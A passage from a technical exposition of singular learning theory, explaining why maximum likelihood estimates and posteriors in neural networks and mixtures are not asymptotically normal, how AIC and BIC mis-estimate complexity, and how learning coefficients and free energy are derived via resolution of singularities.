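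Shun-ichi Amari's group at the RIKEN institute studied the geometry of these models and how it affects training, which can stay slow for a long time near the critical set. Watanabe, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, focused on Bayesian learning. Around 2000 he began applying a theorem from algebraic geometry, Heisuke Hironaka's resolution of singularities, to the error function K. The theorem provides new coordinates in which K is locally a product of powers, however complicated the set of true parameters is. Amari and colleagues complained in 2006 that statisticians had usually excluded singular cases as pathological, even though they are everywhere in hierarchical models.

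## Why the maximum likelihood estimator is not asymptotically normal

The classical derivation obtains the deviation ŵ − w₀ by inverting the Fisher information matrix. In a singular model, w₀ may not be unique and the matrix may not be invertible, and the argument for asymptotic normality then fails.

Maximum likelihood selects the same distribution however the model is parameterized, so the training and generalization errors depend on the shape of the set of distributions near the truth. The estimator's lack of asymptotic normality therefore does not by itself imply that the relation between the two errors breaks down.

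### Strange estimates with ordinary errors

Suppose the regression function is w³x, the inputs and noise are standard normal, and the true function is zero. The slope s = w³ is an ordinary regression coefficient, so its estimate ŝ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The estimate ŵ is the cube root of ŝ, so n^(1/6)ŵ is distributed approximately as the cube root of a standard normal variable. The density of that distribution is zero at the true value, 0, and has two peaks, at about ±0.93. With a million observations, ŵ is still typically about 0.1 from the truth, and halving that distance takes 64 times as many observations.

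The errors still follow the classical relation for one parameter. The generalization error is ½ŵ⁶ = ½ŝ², which averages 1/(2n), and the training error averages −1/(2n), so the gap is 1/n.

In the regression model abx, the data determine only the product ab. Every point on the curve ab = ŝ, where ŝ is the estimated slope, maximizes the likelihood, so the estimate of a has no well-defined distribution unless a further rule picks a point on the curve. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Least-Squares Estimators in Unidentifiable Models* (Hayasaka et al., 2004) finds that the estimates of redundant parameters are never asymptotically normal in a class of simplified networks. The training and generalization errors of abx are still those of a regression with one slope, and the gap between them is 1/n. AIC with d = 2 would add 2/n, so one has to count the dimensions of the set of functions instead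 of the parameters.

Mixtures show the same slow convergence in a more practical setting. Suppose a statistician fits two equally large normal groups, each with variance 1 and with a known overall mean of zero, to data from a single group. Two means a distance u apart raise the overall variance to 1 + u²/4, so to leading order the statistician estimates u² from the amount by which the sample variance exceeds 1.

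With 200 observations, the sample variance has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a value of 1.1 is unremarkable. The best fit to that value is u² = 0.4, which puts the two groups 0.63 apart. With 3,200 observations, the standard deviation falls to 0.025, but a sample variance one standard deviation above 1 still gives a distance of 0.32. The error in u² shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the error in u shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. In about half of all data sets, the sample variance is below 1 and the estimate of u is exactly zero.

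This is bad news for anyone who wants to interpret the groups, but not for prediction. The distribution depends on u², so the generalization error is still of order 1/n. (The expected gap is in fact only 1/2n, because u² cannot be negative and the truth therefore lies on a boundary.)

### Distance and direction

The classical errors change if the set of distributions has a cone point at the true distribution, as with a network whose spare hidden unit could compute any of a continuum of functions. In 1997, Didier Dacunha-Castelle and Élisabeth Gassiat proposed describing such a set in something like polar coordinates, where ξ is a distribution's distance from the true one and ω is its direction. They call a model locally conic if it has such coordinates near the true distribution.

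At ξ = 0 the distribution is the true one, whatever ω is, so the nonidentifiability is confined to the direction. With ω held fixed, ξ is the only parameter left, and in that parameter the model is regular. The slope of the log probability at the truth is

v(x, ω) = ∂/∂ξ log p(x|ξ, ω) at ξ = 0

and ξ is scaled so that the variance of v is 1 for every ω. Each direction therefore has a Fisher information of 1.

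For the network a tanh(bx), when the true function is zero, the direction is b and the distance is |a| times the root mean square of tanh(bx). The variable v is the noise times tanh(bx), rescaled to variance 1.

The calculation now goes in two steps, first over ξ and then over ω. For a fixed direction, the log likelihood exceeds that of the true distribution by approximately

√n ξ Yₙ(ω) − ½nξ², where Yₙ(ω) = (1/√n) Σ v(Xᵢ, ω)

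This is a parabola in ξ with its maximum at ξ̂(ω) = Yₙ(ω)/√n, where its height is ½Yₙ(ω)². So the best direction ω is the one with the largest Yₙ(ω)².

By the central limit theorem, Yₙ(ω) is approximately standard normal for each direction ω. The correlation between Yₙ(ω) and Yₙ(ω′) is the average of v(x, ω)v(x, ω′). As n grows, Yₙ(ω) approaches a Gaussian random field Y(ω), which is a collection of jointly normal variables, one for each ω.

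The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the log of the ratio of the estimate's likelihood to the true distribution's. In a regular model it tends to a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to test whether a smaller model is enough. In a locally conic model it tends to the supremum of Y(ω)² over all directions, if the approximations hold for all directions at once. (Amari and colleagues' formula for the statistic has an extra factor of 2, but their expression for the maximized likelihood gives sup Y² without it.) If ξ cannot be negative, as when it is the share of a mixture component, the supremum is taken only over directions where Y(ω) is positive.

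The training error is the log likelihood gain divided by −n, and the generalization error is about ½ξ̂². This gives

training error ≈ −max Y²/2n

generalization error ≈ max Y²/2n

expected gap ≈ E[max Y²]/n

The two errors are still mirror images of each other, but E[max Y²] has taken the place of d.

The classical result is the special case in which the model is regular. We can then choose coordinates in which the Fisher information matrix is the identity. The directions are all the unit vectors in d dimensions, and Y(ω) is the dot product of ω with a vector Z of d independent standard normal variables. The square of Y(ω) is largest when ω points along Z, where it equals the squared length of Z, a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom and mean d.

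In a singular model the directions form some other set, and the maximum over it can have a mean above or below d. In the network a tanh(bx), for example, Y(b) measures how strongly the noise in the data correlates with the output of a hidden unit of weight b, and fitting the network amounts to searching for the b with the strongest correlation. The unit's output is nearly a straight line when b is tiny and nearly a step when b is huge, and for standard normal inputs these two shapes have a correlation of 0.80. If the shape were fixed in advance, E[Y²] would be 1. Choosing whichever of the two shapes fits the noise better raises the average to 1.38, and including the intermediate values of b raises it further.

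### A cone that can be solved exactly

Amari and colleagues constructed a model simple enough for every quantity to have a formula. Each observation consists of d + 1 measurements with independent normal noise of variance 1. The vector of true means is zero, and the model allows any mean vector on a cone:

μ = ξ (1, cω)/√(1 + c²)

Here ω is a unit vector in d dimensions and ξ can be positive or negative, so the model forms two cones joined at their tips. The number c is the tangent of the angle between the axis and the surface, so a small c makes the cones narrow, and a very large c makes them close to a flat d-dimensional space. The model has d parameters, d − 1 from ω and one from ξ.

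Multiply the sample mean by √n. The result consists of d + 1 independent standard normal variables. Let Z₀ be the one along the axis and A the length of the vector formed by the other d. The best ω points along that vector (or opposite to it, if Z₀ is negative), so that

max Y² = (|Z₀| + cA)²/(1 + c²)

E[max Y²] = (1 + 2c E|Z₀| E[A] + c²d)/(1 + c²)

For d = 11, E|Z₀| is 0.798 and E[A] is 3.242. The table gives the resulting values and the errors for 200 observations. The values are exact for every n because this model's losses are exactly quadratic.

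| Shape c | E[max Y²] | Expected training error, n = 200 | Expected generalization error | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | −0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8.6 | −0.0215 | 0.0215 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 11.6 | −0.0289 | 0.0289 | 0.058 |
| very large | 11 | −0.0275 | 0.0275 | 0.055 |

The classical correction is 11/200 = 0.055 in every row, which is correct only in the limit of a flat cone. It is eleven times too large for a needle, which is nearly a line and so gives the fit little choice of direction. It is slightly too small at c = 3. The cone there has 11 parameters, but its rays spread into all 12 dimensions of the data, which makes the fit slightly more flexible than it would be in a flat 11-dimensional space.

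The estimate is far from normally distributed around the true parameter. Its direction ω̂ is equally likely to be any unit vector, however large the sample. For c = 1, the values of √n ξ̂ fall into two clusters around +2.86 and −2.86, each with a standard deviation of about 0.65, and ξ̂ is almost never within one regular standard error of the true value, 0. The fitted distribution still converges to the true one because ξ̂ shrinks like 1/√n.

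If the true mean were on the cone far from the tip, the surface around it would look flat and the gap would be 11/n for any c. So the size of the correction depends on where the true mean lies, which the analyst does not know.

Linear networks behave similarly. Fukumizu (1999) shows that when a smaller network could represent the true linear map, the expected generalization error of maximum likelihood is larger than the usual theory predicts and depends on the rank of that map.

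A network with 10 inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has 12 weights and represents the 2 × 10 matrices of rank at most 1, which form a set of 11 dimensions. Suppose that the true matrix is zero and the inputs are independent with variance 1. Without the restriction on rank, the least squares estimate multiplied by √n would be a matrix of 20 nearly independent standard normal variables. The restriction replaces this matrix with its best rank-1 approximation, which keeps the larger singular value and drops the other. Therefore max Y² is the square of the larger singular value, and its average is 13.9. If the true matrix had rank 1, the average would be 11.

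Here the expected gap, 13.9/n, exceeds not only 11/n but also the 12/n that one gets from counting every weight. The search for the direction that fits the noise best costs more than the redundant weight adds to the count. (These figures are for the global minimum of the training loss. In simulations of surplus-unit networks reported by Fukumizu (1999), in *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system*, gradient descent passed through a lower generalization error on its way there.)

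### When the likelihood ratio grows without limit

E[max Y²] has been finite so far, but it grows with the number of nearly uncorrelated directions in the model. The maximum of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log m) for large m, so its square is about 2 log m. If a model has arbitrarily many nearly uncorrelated directions, the supremum of Y² is infinite, and the likelihood ratio statistic for finite data keeps growing with n.

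The statistician John Hartigan discovered this in 1985 for normal mixtures. Let the model be a standard normal distribution in which a share a of the observations comes from a second normal group with mean μ, and let the truth be the standard normal distribution alone. The direction is μ, and

v(x, μ) = (exp(μx − μ²/2) − 1)/√(exp(μ²) − 1)

For large means μ and μ′, the correlation between the corresponding directions is approximately exp(−(μ − μ′)²/2). This is about 0.01 when the means are 3 apart, so if μ can be any real number, there are infinitely many nearly uncorrelated directions.

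With finite data, only some of these directions are usable. Most of the variance of v(x, μ) comes from observations near 2μ, and the largest of n standard normal observations is only about √(2 log n). The width of the usable range of means, and therefore the number m of nearly independent directions, is proportional to √(log n), so 2 log m is log log n plus a constant. Hartigan conjectured that the statistic grows at this rate. *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 2003) reports that Peter Bickel and Herman Chernoff, and later Xin Liu and Yongzhao Shao, settled the conjecture.

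The growth is extremely slow, with log log n rising only from 1.9 to 3.0 between a thousand and a billion observations. Someone who simulated the statistic at a few practical sample sizes could easily conclude, wrongly, that it converges.

Fukumizu generalized Hartigan's argument by proving that the likelihood ratio grows without bound if the set of directions contains a sequence of functions v that tend to zero in probability. Because every function in the sequence has variance 1, those far along it must be close to zero for almost all observations and very large for a few rare ones. Such functions are nearly uncorrelated with any fixed function, so one can choose arbitrarily many directions from the sequence that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

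A tanh network with one input has such a sequence if it has at least one spare hidden unit. When its incoming weight is large, the unit computes a step, and its bias sets the step's location. If the step is near the edge of the input distribution, only a few inputs fall beyond it. The rescaled function is then large for those inputs and zero for the rest.

Two spare hidden units can raise the likelihood ratio more than one can, because the difference of two steps is a bump, which can be arbitrarily narrow and sit anywhere. Fukumizu divides the inputs into m intervals of equal weight. Bumps on different intervals don't overlap, so they are uncorrelated. He lets m grow like a small power of n, which makes log m a multiple of log n. In his proof the exponent must be below 1/11 so that the normal approximation holds for all the bumps together. He shows that, for some constant δ > 0, the log likelihood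 ratio exceeds δ log n with a probability that stays above a positive constant as n grows. This lower bound applies whenever the true function needs at least two fewer hidden units than the network has.

With normal noise, a cruder argument gives the same order of growth. The network can fit a single observation perfectly by placing a bump around it that is narrow enough to contain no other observation and as high as that observation's noise. Choosing the observation with the largest noise raises the likelihood ratio statistic to at least the largest of the squares of n standard normal variables, which is typically about 11.5 for 1,000 observations and about 25 for a million.

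The bump also shows that the mirror symmetry between training and generalization error is no longer guaranteed. A bump that reaches halfway to the neighbouring observations and one that is a thousand times narrower fit the data equally well, but the wide one adds some error on new inputs and the narrow one almost none. The low training error therefore no longer determines the generalization error.

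In normal mixtures with known variance, the statistic grows without bound because the means are unbounded, and it has a finite limit once they are bounded. In other models, it can grow without bound even when the parameters are bounded. *Asymptotic properties of mixture-of-experts models* (Olteanu and Rynkiewicz, 2010) studies data in which a share π of the observations may follow the regression y = bx + noise while the rest are pure noise. If the truth is pure noise and the inputs are standard normal, the density ratio for a given b has variance (1 − 2b²)^(−1/2) − 1, which becomes infinite as b approaches 1/√2, or about 0.71. The rescaled functions therefore tend to zero in probability as b approaches this finite value, and Fukumizu's condition applies. Olteanu and Rynkiewicz obtain a finite limit for the statistic when π has a positive lower bound.

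Mixtures with unknown variances are worse still. *Inference for Normal Mixtures* notes that, for any fixed data set, the likelihood goes to infinity if one centers a component on a single observation and lets its variance shrink to zero. The paper concludes that the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator is not well defined, and researchers usually restrict the parameters to avoid the problem.

### Networks with bounded weights

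In *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, Rynkiewicz (2010) proves that a restriction of the same kind is enough for neural networks with one hidden layer and normal noise. He confines the weights to a compact (closed and bounded) set. The vector of all weights must have length at most some large constant M, and each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights must have size at least some small constant η. Under these conditions, and some technical ones on the activation function and the inputs, the likelihood ratio statistic converges to the supremum of the squared positive part of a Gaussian process, and this supremum is finite.

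The upper bound rules out infinitely steep steps and therefore infinitely narrow bumps. Rynkiewicz considers it natural because computers only handle bounded numbers. The lower bounds are more restrictive. They prevent spare units from being switched off, so the network can represent the true function only if the spare units duplicate useful ones. The remaining directions are combinations of a constant, the outputs of the true hidden units, and the first and second derivatives of those outputs. Second derivatives appear because the first-order effects cancel when two duplicates move apart in opposite directions, just as they do when the means of two groups in a mixture separate.

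Rynkiewicz expects that a cleverer parameterization and a longer expansion could relax the lower bounds, but his theorem does not cover that case. He shows that overfitting stays finite on a restricted part of the parameter set, which does not quite contradict Fukumizu's theorem that it is unbounded without the restriction. A practical network has finite weights, but if M is so large that a bump can still isolate single observations in a data set of realistic size, we can infer little about that data set from the finite limit. Rynkiewicz also points out that bounded parameters are not enough in every model with hidden variables, since Gassiat and Christine Keribin showed that the likelihood ratio can still diverge in hidden Markov models.

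### What follows for AIC

At a cone point, AIC's correction of d/n should be E[max Y²]/n, provided the gap between training and generalization error is of order 1/n. In the examples above, d is too large for the needle, slightly too small for the wide cone and the linear network, and far too small for the network with unbounded weights. AIC therefore doesn't always err on the safe side or always overfit.

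Networks fitted by least squares, though, usually seem to overfit. In *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, Hagiwara (2002) studied the case where the training outputs are pure normal noise. He measured the generalization error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the outputs. This choice removes the difficulty with narrow bumps, because a bump around an observation raises the generalization error as much as it lowers the training error. On average, the generalization error then exceeds the noise variance by exactly as much as the training error falls below it. This holds because the output weights can rescale the fitted function, and at the best scale the residuals are uncorrelated with it.

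Both errors therefore depend on the expected maximum of a squared random process, as in the locally conic calculation. Hagiwara bounds this maximum and finds that the expected training error is lower, and the expected generalization error higher, than in a regular model. The result covers networks and radial basis functions (models built from adjustable bumps), but only when the truth is this simple. He describes the result as a first step toward a criterion that would work when the model is larger than necessary.

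Suppose that the outputs are pure noise of variance 1, and that an analyst uses AIC to choose between the zero function, which has no parameters, and a network with one input and two tanh units. Each unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, so the network has 6 parameters, and it has the lower AIC if the likelihood ratio statistic exceeds 12. In a regular model with 6 parameters, the statistic would exceed 12 in 6% of data sets. For the network, fitting a bump around the noisiest observation is enough to raise the statistic above 12 in at least 41% of data sets with 1,000 observations and in more than 99% with 10,000. More data therefore make AIC more likely to select the wrong model.

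Extending AIC did not solve this problem. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, generalized the criterion to networks that cannot represent the true function exactly and to loss functions with regularization terms. Their version, NIC, replaces the parameter count with a measure of complexity that equals the count in the ordinary case. But NIC is still derived by asymptotic expansion, and Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues note that this technique does not apply if the network has more units than the true function needs.

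A heavier penalty helps in some cases. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds (d log n)/(2n) to the training loss, where AIC adds d/n. If the likelihood ratio has a finite limit, a penalty that grows with log n eventually exceeds it, and Rynkiewicz proves that under his conditions BIC selects the true number of hidden units with probability tending to 1. Without bounds on the weights, the penalty and the likelihood ratio can both grow like log n, and the outcome depends on the constants. In the comparison above, BIC selects the larger model only if the statistic exceeds 6 log n, and the bump around one observation yields only about 2 log n, which is too little.

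However, a penalty that finds the right number of units can still be far off as an estimate of the gap between training and generalization error. In the cone model with 11 parameters and 200 observations, BIC adds 0.146, while the true gap is at most 0.058 for any shape of the cone. Amari and colleagues report that simulations comparing AIC with BIC-type penalties had given contradictory results, and they suspect that the simulations mixed regular and singular cases, as well as different kinds of singularities.

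An accurate correction for maximum likelihood would have to use E[max Y²]. Unlike d, this number depends on the unknown true distribution and the limits placed on the parameters, and it has a known formula only in a few special models. The problem arises because maximum likelihood selects the one direction that best matches the noise. Bayesian prediction instead averages over directions, and in the cone model with a uniform prior, its expected generalization error is 1/(2n) regardless of the number of parameters.

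## Why the posterior distribution does not become normal

With plenty of data, the posterior of a regular model is approximately a narrow normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, but the posterior of a singular model concentrates around the whole set of true parameters W₀.

All points of W₀ give the same distribution, so where the posterior concentrates depends on the volume of nearby parameters that are almost as good. After n observations, a parameter with error K has roughly exp(−nK) times the likelihood of the truth. This factor is 0.9 when K = 0.1/n and 0.00005 when K = 10/n. Most of the posterior mass therefore lies on parameters with errors up to a few times 1/n, and the posterior's behaviour depends on how fast the volume of this set shrinks as n grows.

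### Two error functions on a square

We compare the regression functions ax₁ + bx₂ and abx when the true function is zero, the noise is standard normal, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 2. Their errors are K = a² + b² and K = a²b², respectively. The prior is uniform on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Each error takes the same values in all four quarters of this square, so it is enough to do the calculations for a and b between 0 and 1.

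In the regular case, the parameters with K ≤ ε form a quarter disc of radius √ε and area πε/4. In the singular case, they satisfy ab ≤ √ε and fill an area of √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) along the two axes. For ε = 1/10,000, the areas are 0.0000785 and 0.056.

The integral of exp(−nK) over the square is the average likelihood under the prior, relative to the likelihood of the truth and leaving out the noise in the data. For a² + b² it is a product of two one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, which gives π/(4n). For a²b² only the product s = ab matters, and the product of two independent uniform numbers has density −log s. Therefore

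∫∫ exp(−na²b²) da db = ∫₀¹ exp(−ns²)(−log s) ds ≈ (√π/4)(log n + 1.96)/√n

*Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a general formula for the coefficients of such expansions, which yields the same result here. At n = 10,000, the singular integral is about 0.0495 and the regular one 0.0000785, so the singular model has over 600 times as much weight near the truth. With a hundred times as many observations, the regular integral falls by a factor of 100 and the singular one by a factor of only 7.

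At n = 10,000, the posterior for a² + b² is a round hill at the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.007 in every direction and practically all of its mass within 0.03 of the peak. The posterior for a²b² is a cross-shaped ridge that has the same height everywhere along both axes, out to the edges of the square. At the end of an arm, where a = 1, a cross-section is a normal curve in b with a standard deviation of 0.007. At a = 0.1 the arm is ten times as wide, and around the crossing the arms merge into a plateau.

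About 18% of the singular posterior lies in the small square where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero, although this square has only 1% of the prior. The posterior share rises to 42% with a million observations and to 69% with a trillion. So the posterior contracts toward the crossing, but so slowly that much of it remains on the arms at realistic sample sizes.

Noise in the data moves the ridge from the axes to the curve ab = ŝ, where ŝ is the estimated slope. At this sample size, ŝ is typically about 0.007 from zero. The posterior of the product ab becomes normal as n grows, but the posterior of the pair (a, b) doesn't.

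### The learning coefficient and its multiplicity

Write V(ε) for the prior probability of all parameters with K ≤ ε. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, who also uses a²b² as the introductory example, states the general law. If K is analytic (locally equal to its Taylor series) and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. It is a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and d, the number of parameters. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

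In a regular model, the set where K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a²b², the area found above gives λ = ½ and m = 2. For w³x with a true slope of zero, K = ½w⁶, which is at most ε when w is within (2ε)^(1/6) of zero, so λ = 1/6 and m = 1.

For less simple functions, it is easier to work with the zeta function of the model,

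ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior. When z is negative, K^z is infinite on W₀, but the integral stays finite if the volume near W₀ shrinks fast enough to compensate. Where V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the integral behaves like ∫ ε^(z+λ−1) dε, which from 0 to 1 equals 1/(z + λ). This becomes infinite as z falls to −λ. An additional factor of log(1/ε) turns it into 1/(z + λ)². So −λ is the largest pole of the zeta function (a pole is a point where a function becomes infinite in this way), and m is the order of the pole, the power to which 1/(z + λ) appears. The table leaves out constant factors and any factors that stay finite at the pole.

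| Error K | Volume with K ≤ ε | Zeta function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of d squares | ε^(d/2) | 1/(2z + d) | d/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | ε | 1/(2z + 2) | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | √ε log(1/ε) | 1/(2z + 1)² | ½ | 2 |
| ½w⁶ | ε^(1/6) | 1/(6z + 1) | 1/6 | 1 |

Lin proves two rules that cover the second and third rows. If K is a sum of two functions of separate parameters, their learning coefficients add. If K is a product of two such functions, its coefficient is the smaller of the two, and if they are equal, their multiplicities add. The functions a² and b² each have a coefficient of ½, so a² + b² has a coefficient of 1, and a²b² has a coefficient of ½ with multiplicity 2.

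Curvature affects only the constant c. Murfet and colleagues calculate the volume for an error that is a weighted sum of squares in d′ directions, with coefficients c₁, …, c_d′, and is constant in the rest. The volume is proportional to ε^(d′/2)/√(c₁ ⋯ c_d′), so λ = d′/2. Multiplying one coefficient by 100 divides the volume by 10 at every ε. Adding another direction in which the error increases quadratically multiplies the volume by a factor proportional to √ε, which goes to zero as ε shrinks.

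The volume can shrink at different rates near different points of W₀. For the network a tanh(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) with a true function of zero, W₀ consists of the plane a = 0 and the line b₁ = b₂ = 0. The error increases in one direction near the plane, so the local λ is ½ there, and in two directions near the line away from the plane, where the local λ is 1. The share of the posterior near the line therefore falls like 1/√n, and almost all of the posterior ends up near the plane. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local λ.

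### Resolution of singularities

If W₀ has complicated crossings, nobody can read λ off the formula for K. Hironaka's theorem then provides coordinates u₁, …, u_d, possibly different ones for different patches of the parameter set, in which

K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

A change of coordinates also stretches or compresses volume by a factor called the Jacobian. In the new coordinates, the prior times the Jacobian is a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals of u^(2kz+h), each with its largest pole at z = −(h + 1)/2k. So λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/2kⱼ over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in any one patch that attain this value.

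Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through an example with coins. Someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and records the number of heads. The model has three parameters, the two coins' probabilities of heads and the share of picks that go to the first coin. In truth, both coins are fair. Let x be the sum of the two coins' deviations from ½, and y the deviation of the second coin. If the coins are equally likely to come up for a toss, the error near the truth is

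K ≈ x² + 8y⁴

When x = 0 and y ≠ 0, one coin is biased towards heads as much as the other is towards tails. The distribution of the number of heads then changes only at second order in y, as in a normal mixture when the two means move apart. Rescaling y removes the constant 8.

The function x² + y⁴ is a sum, not a product of powers. Now replace x by a new coordinate u with x = y²u. This gives

K = y⁴u² + y⁴ = y⁴(1 + u²), with dx dy = y² du dy

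The factor 1 + u² is never zero, so it does not affect the poles. The remaining factor is y⁴ and the Jacobian is y², so 2k = 4, h = 2 and (h + 1)/2k = ¾. These coordinates cover the region where x is not much larger than y². The patches that cover the rest give ¾ or 1, so λ = ¾ and m = 1. A direct estimate gives the same λ, because K ≤ ε requires x to be within about √ε of zero and y within about ε^(1/4), and the product of these widths is ε^(3/4). A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

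Kurumadani reaches x = y²u in two steps, first x = yx′ and then x′ = yu. Each step is a blow-up, which takes the ratio of two old coordinates as a new one. The ratio x/y has no definite value at the origin because it depends on the direction of approach, so the blow-up replaces the origin with a line that has one point for each direction. Hironaka proved that a finite number of blow-ups is always enough. Different sequences of blow-ups can lead to different coordinates, but λ and m are always the same because the Jacobian accounts for the change in volume. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) explains this for analytic changes of coordinates in general.

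### The shape of the posterior in the limit

So far the data have played no role except through their number. The actual posterior contains the training error Kₙ, which fluctuates around K. Watanabe shows that in the new coordinates the fluctuation has a simple form. With t = nK,

nKₙ = t − √t ξₙ(u)

where ξₙ(u) has mean 0 for every u and variance 2 on W₀. As n grows, it approaches a Gaussian random field ξ(u). (In the cone model, where ξ stood for the distance from the tip, this field is √2 times the field Y(ω) over directions.) The blow-ups are essential for this. In the original coordinates, dividing the fluctuation by √K gives 0/0 on W₀, and the limit depends on the direction of approach. In the new coordinates, every direction has its own point and the field has a definite value there.

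By the volume law, the prior probability that nK lies between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt. (The logarithm of n/t hardly differs from log n for the values of t that matter, so it only contributes a constant.) Multiplying this by exp(−nKₙ) gives the limiting posterior weight

t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u))

on the part of W₀ that has the smallest λ and the largest m for that λ. A fixed weight, which comes from the prior and the Jacobian, determines how much each u counts.

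In a regular model this expression describes a normal distribution. Let v be the deviation from the true parameter, in units where the posterior has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and let Z be a vector of d independent standard normal variables. The exponent is then −½|v|² + v · Z, which equals −½|v − Z|² plus a constant, so the noise Z shifts the center of the posterior but doesn't change its shape.

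In a singular model, no such shift absorbs the noise. Take w³x again, with standard normal inputs, a flat prior and a true slope of zero, and let v = n^(1/6)w. The posterior density is proportional to

exp(−½v⁶ + Zv³)

where Z is the estimated slope times √n, a standard normal variable. In a data set with Z = 0, the density is almost flat from v = −0.7 to 0.7 and has practically vanished at ±1.5. In a data set with Z = 2, there is a peak at v = 1.26, and beside it a long shoulder around zero at about a seventh of the height. More observations make the posterior narrower in w, but Z has the same distribution for every n, so the shape continues to differ from one data set to the next.

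If W₀ is a continuum, the noise also shifts posterior weight along it. In the cone model with a uniform prior, the total weight of each direction ω, summed over all distances from the tip, is proportional to exp(½Y(ω)²). A direction with Y = 2 therefore has 7.4 times the weight of one with Y = 0, although at the tip every direction describes the true distribution equally well.

### Free energy, and where BIC goes wrong

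Bayesian statisticians compare models by the probability that each assigned to the data in advance, averaged over its prior. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy:

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

The likelihood in the integral equals exp(−nLₙ(w₀)), where w₀ is any true parameter, times exp(−nKₙ(w)). The first factor does not depend on w. The second integrates to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), as in the examples on the square, times a random factor that depends on the field ξ. The free energy is therefore

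Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

The theorem assumes analyticity and a closed, bounded parameter set. It also requires the variance of the log density ratio, log(q(x)/p(x|w)), to be at most a constant multiple of its mean near W₀. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) argues that the theory is inherently asymptotic and that its conditions often have to hold in the transformed coordinates, where they are hard to check. It develops a version for finite samples.

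With λ = d/2 and m = 1, the expansion becomes nLₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n. This is n times the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), except that BIC uses the loss of the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes only a bounded difference in a regular model. BIC comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss around the estimate with a quadratic function and calculates the resulting Gaussian integral. This integral contains the volume (2π/n)^(d/2)/√(det I), where det I is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. At a singular point the determinant is zero, so the volume is infinite.

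The Laplace approximation also works poorly near a singularity. For the network a tanh(bx) at a = 1 and b = 0.1, the Fisher information matrix has one eigenvalue of about 0.000002. With 10,000 observations, the approximation has a standard deviation of about 7 in the corresponding direction. Moving one standard deviation in that direction gives a = 8 and b = −0.6, which changes the network's slope at zero from 0.1 to −4.8. The data would clearly rule out this second network, but the quadratic function used in the approximation differs little between the two points.

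BIC avoids the infinite volume by dropping the determinant, but it keeps the power n^(−d/2). For a²b² and 10,000 observations, BIC's penalty is log n = 9.2, while the average likelihood of 0.0495 corresponds to a penalty of 3.0. BIC therefore underestimates the probability of the data by a factor of about 500, and this factor grows with n. Murfet and colleagues point out that, according to BIC, deep networks should almost never be chosen because d is so large, but that this conclusion rests on an approximation that is not valid for such models.

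They also tested the Laplace approximation on small networks. They trained all the weights, froze those in the early layers and then approximated the posterior over the weights in the last one or two layers, of which there were at most 18. Its predictions had generalization errors at least ten times as high as those of the other methods, which included sampling from the posterior.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, describes two replacements for BIC. One, called sBIC, puts an estimate of λ in the place of d/2. The other, WBIC, needs no separate estimate. It raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n before forming the posterior and then averages nLₙ(w) over the result. With this power, the weight t^(λ−1) exp(−t) becomes t^(λ−1) exp(−βt), and the average of t rises from λ to λ/β, which is λ log n. This is exactly the penalty in the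 free energy. (The noise term also becomes negligible, because the low power flattens it along with the rest.)

The generalization error of Bayes prediction can be derived from the free energy. The probability that the model assigns to the next observation, given the first n, is the probability of all n + 1 observations divided by that of the first n. The expected generalization error is therefore the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1, minus the expected loss of the true distribution on one observation. The λ log n term in the free energy increases by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is approximately λ/n. This argument is incomplete because the bounded remainder could change by a similar amount at each step, but Watanabe proves the result another way.

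### The influence of the prior

In a regular model, a smooth, positive prior has no effect on the leading terms. In a singular model, the prior can change λ itself, and we can calculate the size of this change in the cone model. We write r for the signed distance from the tip, to distinguish it from the random field, and assume the true mean is at the tip, so K = ½r².

With a uniform prior on r and on the directions, the integral over r in the free energy can be done exactly:

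∫ exp(√n rY − ½nr²) dr = √(2π/n) exp(½Y²)

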